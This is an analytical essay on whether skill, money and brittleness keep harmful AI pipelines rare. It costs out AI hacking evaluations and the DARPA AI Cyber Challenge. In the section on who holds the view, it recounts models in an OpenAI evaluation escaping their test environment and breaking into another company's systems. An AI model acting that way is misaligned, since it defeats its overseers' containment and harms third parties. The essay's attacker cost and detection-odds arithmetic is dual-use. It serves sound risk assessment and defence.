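# Expertise, cost and brittleness as barriers to building harmful AI pipelines

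## What a harmful AI pipeline is, and why few people were expected to build one

A harmful AI pipeline is a chain of AI models, software tools and control code built to do damage, in which each step's output feeds the next. Most of the public evidence concerns computer security, where such a chain might search thousands of programs for exploitable flaws. The same approach could be used for fraud, propaganda or, with far more obstacles, biological weapons. The number of people who can build one matters because security planning has long assumed that skilled attackers are few.

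### Models, harnesses and pipelines

A system that reads a company's invoices and files them is a harmless example of an AI pipeline. At its centre is a *model*, a trained neural network that takes in text or images and returns text. Given a scanned invoice, the model can return the supplier's name, the date and the amount due, but it can't open the mailbox where the invoice arrived, look up last month's invoices or save anything to a folder. The *harness* is the software around the model that adds these abilities. It includes tools, memory, and a loop that calls the model, carries out the action it proposes and feeds back the result. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) similarly defines the harness as the software and settings through which a language model receives context, uses tools, maintains state and resumes work. Hugging Face's *Harness,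 Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that go into the model and "harness" for the loop, but many writers on security use the two words interchangeably.

The *pipeline* is the whole chain of steps. One program collects attachments from the mailbox, and a model extracts the figures. Ordinary, non-AI code checks that the line items add up to the total and that the supplier is on the approved list. A second model call picks the budget heading, and more code files the document or, if a check failed, sends it to a clerk. An accountant who knows these steps but can't program could describe them in plain English to a *coding assistant*, an AI product that writes, runs and repairs software on request. The software around the model is a *bespoke harness* because people laid out the steps in advance for one kind of task.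 With a general-purpose agent harness such as Claude Code, the user would instead give the instruction "file this month's invoices" and the model would choose the steps.

The model in the invoice system never plans anything. The accountant's knowledge is built into the order of the steps and the checks between them, so a fairly limited model is enough. A harmful pipeline can likewise be dangerous even if none of its parts has anything like general intelligence.

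Stanislav Fort, whom Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) identifies as founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, has published some evidence for this. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* splits AI security work into separate jobs: scanning a large body of code for places worth a look, detecting a flaw, sorting real flaws from false alarms, writing a patch, and sometimes constructing an exploit, which is a working attack on the flaw. He tested AI models on separate pieces of this work, including telling false alarms from real flaws and reasoning about how a flaw might be exploited. For one detection test, he gave eight small or cheap models a single function from the FreeBSD operating system, containing a flaw that Anthropic had showcased as a find of its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. All eight spotted the flaw, including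 one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of words by which providers bill). But they didn't have to find the function among hundreds of thousands of files, because Fort had done that for them, as a well-designed harness would. When he ran six models three times each on the repaired function, only one recognised it as safe every time. The designer of a pipeline built on the other five would have to know to add a step to catch their false alarms.

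### What changes when the goal is harmful

A harmful AI pipeline is built in much the same way as a harmless one. A defender's pipeline and an attacker's can share every stage up to the last, where one produces a patch and the other an exploit. *Hacking with AI*, a 2024 report from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, found that individual outputs overlap too. Code or email text that helps a hacker looks very similar to what helps anyone else, so it is hard to design safeguards that block only the hacker's.

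The attacker's circumstances are very different from the accountant's, though. A target's defenders patch their systems and watch for intruders, while bookkeeping has no such opponents. The accountant can phone a supplier about an odd figure or pay a contractor to fix the code, but an attacker can't do either openly. A provider that sells model access for bookkeeping may refuse the attacker's requests or close the account. The attacker's task is easier in one respect, because bookkeeping has to be right nearly every time, while a criminal who targets a thousand companies can accept 990 failures if they don't expose him.

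### The reassuring argument

One can argue from these circumstances that harmful pipelines will remain limited to a few people. No single author seems to make the full argument, so the version below is reconstructed from views that different people hold.

1. Dangerous results come from pipelines that people designed, and not from a model left to itself. This is an empirical claim. A model in off-the-shelf agent software that did comparable damage on a short instruction, with no expert's plan behind it, would refute it.
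2. Designing such a pipeline takes rare skill and a lot of money. This is empirical too, and people without security training who built working pipelines on small budgets, whether in trials or in criminal cases, would refute it.
3. Pipelines break easily, and a pipeline built for one field does not work in another. Here two empirical claims travel together. Long unattended runs that recover from their own errors would refute the claim about breaking; a system that did well in a field its designers never had in mind, with little rebuilding, would refute the claim about transfer.
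4. So the actors capable of serious AI-assisted harm stay few. This is the conclusion, and it carries a prediction that anyone can check: sophisticated attacks should keep coming from a small and mostly skilled set of groups.

Even if the premises about design, cost and brittleness are all true, the conclusion also depends on builders keeping their pipelines to themselves, since a few builders could supply many users. The history of hacking gives little support for that assumption. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls that the seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. That was partly bravado, but doing damage then did require skill. "Script kiddies" could do damage without that skill by running tools that others had written, and the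 number of potential attackers grew once the tools spread.

The small number of people able to build a harmful pipeline may also be less reassuring than it appears, because automation directly affects how many targets they can reach. A dozen groups with a pipeline that runs unattended could harm more organisations than a hundred groups working by hand.

### Skill, money, upkeep and access

The premise about skill and money combines requirements that can be met separately, and upkeep and access to a model should also be considered separately. A builder needs *skill*, which includes both knowledge of the field (what a valid invoice looks like, or an exploitable flaw) and the engineering ability to turn that knowledge into software. The builder also needs *money* for development before the first use, and for model calls and computing each time the pipeline is used. *Upkeep* means keeping the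 pipeline working when a supplier changes its invoice layout or a target updates its systems. Finally, the builder needs *access to a model* good enough for the job, either through a provider that may be monitoring use or by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can run without its maker's supervision.

Lowering one of these barriers can leave the others in place. A coding assistant might supply the engineering skill but not restore a banned account. An open-weight model removes the need for a provider, but its user still has to find computing power and a plan. The barrier that stops a project also depends on who is building it. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) as a ladder that each actor climbs towards a gate, the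 point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. Nobody starts at the bottom. A criminal organisation may have money and infrastructure, while a lone expert may have the knowledge and little else. AI adds some of the missing rungs. On this view, a capability is dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm.

The picture also shows that the list of four is too short for some fields. In cyber operations, nearly everything on the ladder is digital. In biology, an actor also needs materials and a laboratory, and a nuclear weapon requires centrifuges and fissile material. No pipeline supplies those. Musheno's contrast, however, is about obstacles in the world, and it would hold even if a single pipeline could do the digital work in all three fields.

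### Who holds the view, and how firmly

Fort comes closest to stating the premise about human design. "The moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model," he writes, and he names security expertise and engineering as the actual bottleneck. SANS, a security training organisation, makes a similar claim in a heading, "The Harness Matters More Than the Model". AISLE sells a system of the kind Fort describes, so he has a commercial reason to say the value lies there. He is also describing a defender's bottleneck, since AISLE needs software maintainers to trust and accept its reports, and a stream of false alarms would ruin it. An attacker can try a candidate flaw, discard it if it fails and lose only some time. Fort's evidence is therefore stronger support for the view that expertise matters for a reliable product than for the view that it matters for a crime. He also finds that cheap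 open models suffice for much of the detection work, which weakens the idea that money or access will keep people out and makes the argument for a barrier depend almost entirely on skill.

Others hold the premise about skill in a weaker form, or only for the present. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay that is otherwise mostly a warning, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Schneier write that "The most skilled will likely retain an edge for now". PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, accepts that AI agents can find serious unknown flaws but disputes that attackers have just received a massive upgrade. It lists expertise among the things such work has always required.

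DFRLab's report was better supported when it was published. In June 2023 its researchers had four people, three of whom had never programmed, attempt hacking exercises with the help of either ChatGPT or a search engine. The model helped novices produce working code faster, but they were poorly equipped to notice when its output was false. The report also found no evidence that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human help. The sample was tiny, and the finding about autonomy is now out of date. Musheno recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models in an internal security evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, moving from one machine to the next without a person directing the steps. This casts doubt on the premise about human design. It is weaker evidence about what outsiders could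 do, because the models were running inside OpenAI's own evaluation and few criminals have a comparable setup.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024) give the premise about brittleness conditional support. In *The PPOu Framework*, they reason that if an AI system is "extremely expensive and finicky" and produces malware no better than existing methods do, the threat is probably small even where misuse is technically feasible. They don't claim that any real system fits this description. None of these authors defends the claim that a pipeline built for one field fails in another, which seems to be more of a background assumption than a position.

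### The claim that attacker scarcity is ending

The opposing side takes its vocabulary from the company Irregular, whose *Offense at Scale* defines *attacker scarcity* as the assumption that sophisticated attacks require rare expertise and a lot of time, which limits how many targets face serious pressure at once. On this account, a software company with 50 employees is safe from expert intruders even if its defences are poor, because the experts have more valuable targets. Large firms also benefit, since they can plan for a limited number of serious attempts. Irregular argues that AI models are removing this protection by reducing the expertise and time needed for the hardest steps of an attack. This can happen even with a person still in charge, as long as a model speeds up the steps at which attackers used to wait for a specialist.

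Irregular cites its own tests as evidence, particularly an expert-level exercise in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in a digital-signature service. Irregular says that until recently, tasks like this one separated leading models from real experts. It gives no success rate or cost for the exercise. Irregular sells this kind of security evaluation, so it gains if readers take the threat seriously. It also grows more confident, saying at the start that the assumption "may no longer be true" and at the end that the time for relying on it is over. The claim may still be right, and people with other interests have reached similar conclusions.

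One of them is Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting software flaws for a living. Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) holds that "a scarcity of elite attention" has protected ordinary targets as much as good engineering has. Elite researchers study browsers because browsers are valuable and prestigious, and leave alone the routers and printers in regional banks and hospital chains. Venture in Security's *how ai is actually remaking security* likewise says that most flaws go unexploited partly because attackers, too, have limited people and attention. Ptacek thinks this scarcity is disappearing. His main evidence is a flaw-finding process that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described to him, in which a short script runs a coding agent and a second pass verifies each result. Ptacek reports a success rate of almost 100% and thinks anyone could write the scripts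 in 15 minutes.

If that generalises, it seriously weakens the premise that the necessary skill is rare, at least for finding flaws. But Ptacek is relaying an account from an employee of the model's maker, and a completed attack takes more than finding a flaw. He also reports doubts from two friends, neither of whom disputed the overall trend. One, at a large vendor, expects layered defences to keep exploits difficult even when flaws are easy to find, and thinks people who can use specialist analysis tools will still have the advantage. The other points out that much technique has never been written down, so models may not have learned it.

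A scarcity of capable attackers has failed to prevent serious harm before. Lawfare describes the self-spreading programs of the years around 2000, such as Code Red and SQL Slammer, which one researcher estimates caused over $250 billion in losses (in 2025 dollars) between 1999 and 2004. States were not behind these programs. They spread through insecure Microsoft software, which suggests that the number of capable attackers depends on the state of the defences as well as on the available talent.

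### Judging likelihood: the PPOu framework

Much of this disagreement comes from people citing different kinds of evidence. Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, devised their framework to separate these kinds. They distinguish three stages for an AI system X and a malicious use Y.

*Plausibility* is about whether X can do Y even once. Testers act as the adversary and try to make X do Y. If they fail, they can't rule out that a better prompt, a new tool or a second attempt would have succeeded. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

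*Performance* is how well X does Y, including how reliably, at what cost, with how much effort, and how much better than the alternatives. In one experiment, researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators a mix of human-written and AI-written letters, and the AI letters drew replies only a few percent less often. Researchers most often leave out the comparison with alternatives. When students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest potential pandemic pathogens, the result alarmed policymakers, but nobody had checked what the students could have found with a search engine. That comparison is needed to measure *uplift*, which is what a person achieves with AI minus what the same person would achieve without it.

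*Observed use* is evidence about whether anyone does Y with X in the real world, who does it, and how often. It comes from journalism, incident databases and companies' monitoring of their own users. This evidence is the most direct but also the most skewed, because competent criminals hide and the cases that are discovered may differ systematically from those that aren't.

The framework helps clarify what each piece of evidence can establish about the reassuring argument. Fort's test on an isolated function is mostly evidence about plausibility. The premises about skill, money and brittleness are claims about performance, so a single demonstration can't settle them, whether it succeeds or fails. The conclusion that capable actors will remain few is a claim about observed use, and a shortage of known cases could mean either that there are few attackers or that investigators have missed them.

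The framework fits pipelines imperfectly. Goldstein and Sastry note that they mainly discuss people's uses of an AI system, not automated uses such as those by AI agents. For a pipeline, X has to include the harness as well as the model. The likelihood of misuse then depends on who can build or obtain the harness, which can't be learned by testing the model alone.

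## What a pipeline costs to build, run and maintain

A pipeline that costs $300,000 to build may be cheap for a gang that uses it a thousand times but far too expensive for someone with a single target. The cost of building one is therefore a poor guide to who can afford it. A better measure is the average cost per success, which is the total cost of building and using the pipeline divided by the number of successes.

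### The cost of one success

The average cost works out as:

cost per success = (F + M)/S + [p·c_s + (1 − p)·c_f]/p

F is the fixed cost, which is everything the builder spends before the first use. M is the cost of upkeep over the pipeline's life, and S is the number of successes in that time. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and it costs c_s if it succeeds and c_f if it fails. The term (F + M)/S is each success's share of the building and upkeep costs. The rest is the running cost per success. An attempt costs p·c_s + (1 − p)·c_f on average, and one success takes 1/p attempts on average.

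Suppose a pipeline costs $300,000 to build and $60,000 to maintain, and achieves 1,000 successes before it becomes useless. Building and maintenance then cost $360 per success. If one attempt in five succeeds, each success takes five attempts on average. A successful attempt costs $5 and a failed one $20, because a failing run often continues until it hits its limit. The one success and four failures add $85, bringing the total to $445 per success.

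Someone else who got a copy would pay nothing to build it and $10,000 to install and maintain it. Over 1,000 successes, that is $10 each. Adding the same $85 brings the total to $95 per success.

| | 1,000 successes | One success |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the pipeline | $445 each | $360,085 |
| Copies the pipeline | $95 each | $10,085 |

Running cost is $85 in all four cases, so the whole difference comes from building and upkeep. These fixed costs deter small and one-off users most, because those users have few successes to spread the costs over. In this example, building and upkeep cost more than running the pipeline until it has succeeded about 4,200 times.

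Sharing the tool removes the fixed cost for everyone after the first builder. A copier with one target then pays almost entirely for upkeep, and pays less for that if the person who shares the tool also maintains it. But defenders are more likely to study a tool that many people use, which would lower both p and S.

A one-off user can also use an off-the-shelf agent instead of building a pipeline. Suppose the agent succeeds in only one attempt in fifty, at the same cost per attempt. A success then takes, on average, one run at $5 and 49 at $20, or $985. The purpose-built pipeline becomes cheaper only after 400 successes. A high fixed cost therefore does little to stop people who can tolerate a low success rate, provided an off-the-shelf agent can do the job at all.

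### The price of a token and the price of a task

Running costs depend heavily on the price of using models, which has fallen fast. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the cheapest models that reached a given level of ability at different dates. Across six benchmarks, the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 cost $0.12 per million tokens and scored 53% on the same questions. Epoch cautions that the steepest falls are recent and may not persist.

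The price of a job falls more slowly than the price of a token, because newer models tend to use more tokens per job. Many write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the buyer pays for those tokens too. To account for this, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. By this measure, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. The evidence is thinner for software engineering (19 models) than for science questions (93 models).

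Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models of the day rose 3 to 18 times a year, because those models were bigger and reasoned for longer. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, argues that the well-known charts of the length of tasks AI agents can complete leave out cost, although the number of tokens generated per task has grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. Epoch AI replies that the high cost may not last, since the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. Both can be right, because an attack that last year's best model could just manage becomes cheap, while one that only the newest model can manage may cost more to attempt than any attack did a year ago.

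There is still disagreement about how fast the price of a fixed task is falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices from across the market and estimates that, with capability held constant, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). In the central estimate, the entire fall came in 2025, with none in the first seven months of 2026.

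Zhu can't establish whether the index for completed tasks rose or fell. Two versions of it rise and a third falls, but the uncertainty interval of each includes zero change. Zhu has therefore withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version of the paper. The main difficulty is that the token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months.

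Epoch researchers Emberson and Roodman estimate a much faster fall, with the cost of completing tasks dropping about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI (2026) presents AI as getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology. Zhu's per-task data can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

Attackers can pick the cheapest model that works, so studies that track the cheapest model are more relevant here than a whole-market index. Based on those studies, a reasonable guess is that the cost of running a fixed attack falls several-fold each year. It is only a guess, because benchmark questions aren't attacks and because even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell more slowly. Among models of above-median capability, the lowest price per token dropped by about 37% a year.

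The prices customers pay have also fallen. Fortune (2026) reports that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens, down from a peak of $1.15 in March, according to Ramp, a corporate spending platform. Some of the drop is probably due to customers moving to cheaper models, since frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

The choice of model can affect cost more than a year or two of falling prices. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on data-analysis tasks. At October 2026 list prices, a basic run cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a GLM model, a difference of about 150 times. If failures are harmless and easy to recognise, the cheaper model costs less per success unless it succeeds less than 1/150 as often. Adding orchestration to the basic agent also multiplied the cost per task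 by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of agents.

### What frontier cyber evaluations cost to run

In tests on hacking tasks, recent models have mostly been cheap to run. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At Irregular's limit of 1,000 turns of the agent's loop, the average cost per attempt was under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

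When most attempts fail, the cost of one attempt understates the cost of a success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes "expected cost per success", the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded, which is the running-cost half of the formula above. In one challenge, on the misuse of a cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, so a success cost $224. In another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. The successful runs there cost only $7.15 on average, so more than 99% of the money went on failed runs.

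Irregular concludes that such challenges should be treated as practically solved, because many criminals can afford these sums. That seems right about affordability, but the estimates are less reliable than they look. A single success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%, so the estimates may rest on very few successes. The costs are also averages, so at a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker who budgets exactly $224 has a more than one-in-three chance of getting no successes.

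Anthropic's search for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system shows the same gap between the cost of one lucky run and the cost of the whole search. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50. But nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, and the thousand runs together cost just under $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was probably in the hundreds of dollars. The comparable published figure from the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automated flaw-finding systems, is $152 per task.

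A bigger token budget makes a run more likely to succeed but also makes a failed run more expensive. AISI found that success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, and gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the short runs and about 167 million with the long ones, so someone who can retry freely would do better with the short runs.

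Short runs never solve some tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On difficult challenges, the cost per success therefore falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker has to find the budget with the lowest cost per success by trial and error, which adds to development costs. Costs are also hard to forecast. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that token use varied widely between runs as well as between problems, and that runs using more tokens were not more successful.

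Longer attacks cost far more. According to The Decoder, AISI found across 289 software and cyber tasks that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. At the 68 cents per million that American businesses pay on average, a billion tokens would cost $680, and could cost many times that with a frontier model. Extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs, and very little when feedback is slow or missing. These costs may therefore not carry over to fields where an attacker can't quickly find out whether a step worked.

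One of AISI's longer tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Counting failed attempts, that is at most 333 million tokens per success. This would cost roughly $3,300 at $10 per million input tokens, the highest input price in *Same Context, Different Agents*, but that estimate doesn't account for Mythos Preview's own price or the higher price of output tokens. AISI expects performance to improve further with a larger token budget.

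### What the published costs leave out

The evaluators count token costs but leave out most of an attacker's other expenses, most clearly labour. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* tested several models on a staging copy of AISI's own research platform. One model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' data, for under £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, but it also occupied AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams for a two-week sprint. Even one person on a salary of £60,000 would earn about £2,300 in that time, more than twice the token bill.

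The easiest method to start, having a coding agent simply review the source code, needed the most human time. The agent reported many "high" and "critical" flaws, and AISI's most experienced engineers had to work out which were real. An attacker who instead tests the reported flaws on the target risks being noticed. Other tasks are coming to need less human labour. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that Claude Code can now write and run the necessary scripts on demand, although some non-technical people may still find it daunting to install.

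AISI's agent also began with a researcher's access to a machine inside the platform. An outsider would have to gain that access first, and would need servers and accounts to work from. Irregular says that an unsophisticated attacker who can't reproduce the evaluators' harness will pay more per success than the evaluators did, while one who invests in good tooling may pay less.

The formula assumes that an attacker can keep retrying with the same odds, but defenders may notice failed attempts and block further ones. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system missed the agent, but a more advanced one flagged its repeated attempts to assume credentials. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 10% risk that defenders notice and permanently block the way in. An attacker who succeeds in 20% of attempts then has about a 71% chance of eventually getting in. With the 1.7% success rate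 from Irregular's first challenge, that chance drops to about 15%, however much money the attacker has. Cheap retries are therefore much less useful against a single well-monitored target than the cost per success implies. Irregular accepts this and recommends its measure mainly for assessing attackers who go after many targets and can move on when one attempt fails.

The evaluations also end when the model reaches its technical goal. A criminal still has to turn access into money, which may mean finding data worth a ransom, negotiating with the victim and collecting payment anonymously. If one break-in in ten led to a payment, the copied pipeline's cost would rise from $95 per success to $950 per paying victim, not counting time spent negotiating. Someone who only wants to cause damage avoids these added costs.

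## What the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge shows about cost

The figure of $152 per task comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build programs that find and repair software flaws without human help, known as cyber reasoning systems. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its health counterpart. Seven finalists built pipelines for the same job with the same budget, and each one's spending is public. This spending is a useful check on the $152 figure, which suggests that almost anyone could afford automated flaw-finding.

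### How the contest worked

Forty-two teams entered. The top seven in the August 2024 semifinal won $2 million each (DARPA, 2024) and had a year to prepare for the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of that final in *SoK*, based on the systems' code, the organisers' database and discussions with every finalist. They are insiders, since some belong to Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, and others to Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest.

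In the scored round in the summer of 2025, the systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial AI models. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on its system, the rules barred human intervention, and the systems had almost no internet access beyond the approved models.

The targets were real open-source programs, such as the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, in which the organisers had planted flaws. Most of these were new flaws inspired by old ones, so that AI models couldn't have memorised the answers in training. In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the program, while in the other 32 the system received a recent change to the code and had to look for flaws there.

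A *proof of vulnerability*, an input that makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing it, earned up to 2 points. A *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw and keeps the program working, earned up to 6. Systems could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a warning from another analysis tool was genuine. A *bundle* groups the submissions that concern one flaw, so that the program's maintainers can see the proof, the patch and any related warning together. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points, but one with any wrong pairing lost points.

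Proofs, patches and assessments lost value over time, falling to half their initial value at the deadline. A system that submitted a correct proof and a correct patch halfway through would get 1.5 points for the proof and 4.5 for the patch. Bundling them would add half their sum, or 3 points, for a total of 9. An attacker would want only the proof, which accounts for 1.5 of those points.

The organisers then multiplied the score for each challenge by

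1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of accurate submissions among those that counted as either accurate or inaccurate. At 90% accuracy a system lost almost nothing, and at 50% it lost about 6%. Extra proofs of a flaw that the system had already proved didn't count against it.

### What the $152 paid for

The $152 figure comes from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, DARPA's manager for the contest, presented at the award ceremony. The slides put the seven teams' spending in the final at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on models and the rest on computing. They define the $152 as the cost of one successful task, where a task can be a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle. Some news coverage omitted this definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* has a heading with "$152 Per Fix", and Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost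 critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) describes the figure as far below the cost of human labour.

Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of separate achievements on offer. Even a generous estimate of that number is only about 1,120. It assumes that every team found and patched every flaw that any of the seven found or patched, and judged all 13 warnings correctly, and it includes the 91 correct bundles that Zhang and colleagues report. The official count therefore almost certainly includes repeats, such as several inputs that expose the same flaw. The system of one team, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, which would make up about half of the count if all of them were included.

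The same spending gives very different unit costs depending on what it is divided by:

| Unit | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Successful submission by any team | about 2,360 | $152 |
| One team's run on one program, including 5 unscored ones | 371 | about $970 |
| Distinct planted flaw found | 54 | about $6,650 |
| Distinct planted flaw patched | 43 | about $8,350 |

The cost per distinct flaw is the most relevant of these to an attacker, who gains little from a second proof of the same flaw. But $6,650 overstates the cost for someone who runs only one system, because seven teams paid separately to find many of the same flaws. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, found 28 flaws for $39,600, or about $1,400 each.

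Published success rates differ too. DARPA first announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%. The contest's administrator later determined that only 63 had been planted, which raised the share to 86%, according to an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The number found stayed at 54, so the correction doesn't change the cost per flaw. Teams patched 43 flaws, which is 80% of the 54 found and 68% of the 63 planted. DARPA mistakenly gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that teams patched.

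The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Including those 25 lowers the cost per distinct flaw to about $4,500.

Models accounted for only 23% of the teams' spending. Even if the models had been free, each planted flaw found would still have cost about $5,100 in computing. Much of that computing probably went to *fuzzing*, an older method in which software feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. Falling model prices therefore save less on such a pipeline than on an agent that mostly calls a model. Trail of Bits was an exception, as slightly more than half of its spending went to models.

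The budget limits don't seem to have held most teams back. Five of the seven used less than a quarter of their model credit, and Lacrosse used 8% of its computing budget. Higher spending didn't reliably lead to a better score. Theori, a company that came third, spent $151 per point, while the fourth-placed team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, spent $490.

### What it cost to build the systems

The $359,000 covers about six days of operation. It leaves out two years of expert engineering, which is part of the fixed cost in the formula for cost per success. The prize money gives a rough idea of the size of that engineering cost. The seven semifinal winners shared $14 million, and the top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. These prizes total $22.5 million, about 63 times what the teams spent in the scored round.

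The prizes are a poor measure of what the teams spent, though. According to Trail of Bits, each finalist received its $2 million to refine its system over the following year, so this is the closest thing to a development budget. The $8.5 million in the final was a reward for finished work. The prizes also don't show how much universities and companies were already paying in salaries, or how much the 35 teams that didn't reach the final spent.

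The true cost may have been much lower. Trail of Bits says all seven systems together took "thousands of hours" of work. Even 10,000 hours at $150 an hour would cost $1.5 million, or about $214,000 per system. "Thousands of hours" is vague and could easily be an understatement, but it suggests that $2 million may be closer to the top of the range than the middle.

The difference between the two estimates of building cost matters less for a short campaign than one might expect, because building costs much more per flaw than running on either estimate. Spread over the 28 flaws that Trail of Bits found, $2 million adds about $71,400 per flaw and $214,000 adds about $7,700, compared with a running cost of $1,400. The building cost per flaw would stay above the running cost until the system had found about 1,400 flaws on the higher estimate, or 150 on the lower one.

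Development used models as well as people. DARPA reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits to support development for the final. The total of $1.05 million is nearly 13 times the model bill for the scored round, although some of the credits may have paid for that round.

A criminal group could skip much of this work. It wouldn't need to produce patches or bundles, and the winning system ran eight separate agents just for patching. It would also have no reason to make its system run unattended for six days. But it would have to recruit people with the same skills in secret, and it wouldn't have DARPA to supply realistic test targets and technical support.

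### Seven designs for one job

All seven finalists built custom harnesses, but they differed in how much they fixed in advance and how much they left to the model. The table compares their final scores with their points for proofs alone, before accuracy penalties. The points for proofs better indicate how useful a system would be to an attacker, although they depend on speed as well as the number of flaws found.

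| Team | Main idea | Final score | Points for proofs | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Combine many independent methods | 392.8 | 79.7 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Experts fix the workflow in advance | 219.4 | 52.5 | $39,600 |
| Theori | Let AI agents lead | 210.7 | 58.1 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Simple structure, many AI strategies | 153.7 | 54.8 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | Cover as many techniques as possible | 135.9 | 47.9 | $57,800 |
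| 42-b3yond-6ug | Rely mainly on conventional fuzzing | 105.0 | 70.4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Coordinate several models | 9.6 | 1.7 | $7,800 |

Trail of Bits came closest to the view that such systems work because of human expertise. Its engineers divided the job into small, well-defined steps and called a model only where conventional tools fell short. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they thought a mid-range model was enough once an expert had broken the problem down. The team finished second while spending less than half as much as the winner, which is good evidence for that approach.

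Theori, by contrast, gave its agents as much freedom as possible. Its system listed suspected flaws, and then agents filtered the list, tried to prove each flaw was real and wrote patches. Theori spent less than Trail of Bits and earned more points for proofs, but finished behind it because it submitted so many bad patches.

Shellphish, a team of academics, built 53 components and a platform to coordinate them. Its system covered more techniques than any other but came fifth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the team over-engineered the system at the expense of reliability, and that it missed flaws that basic methods could have caught.

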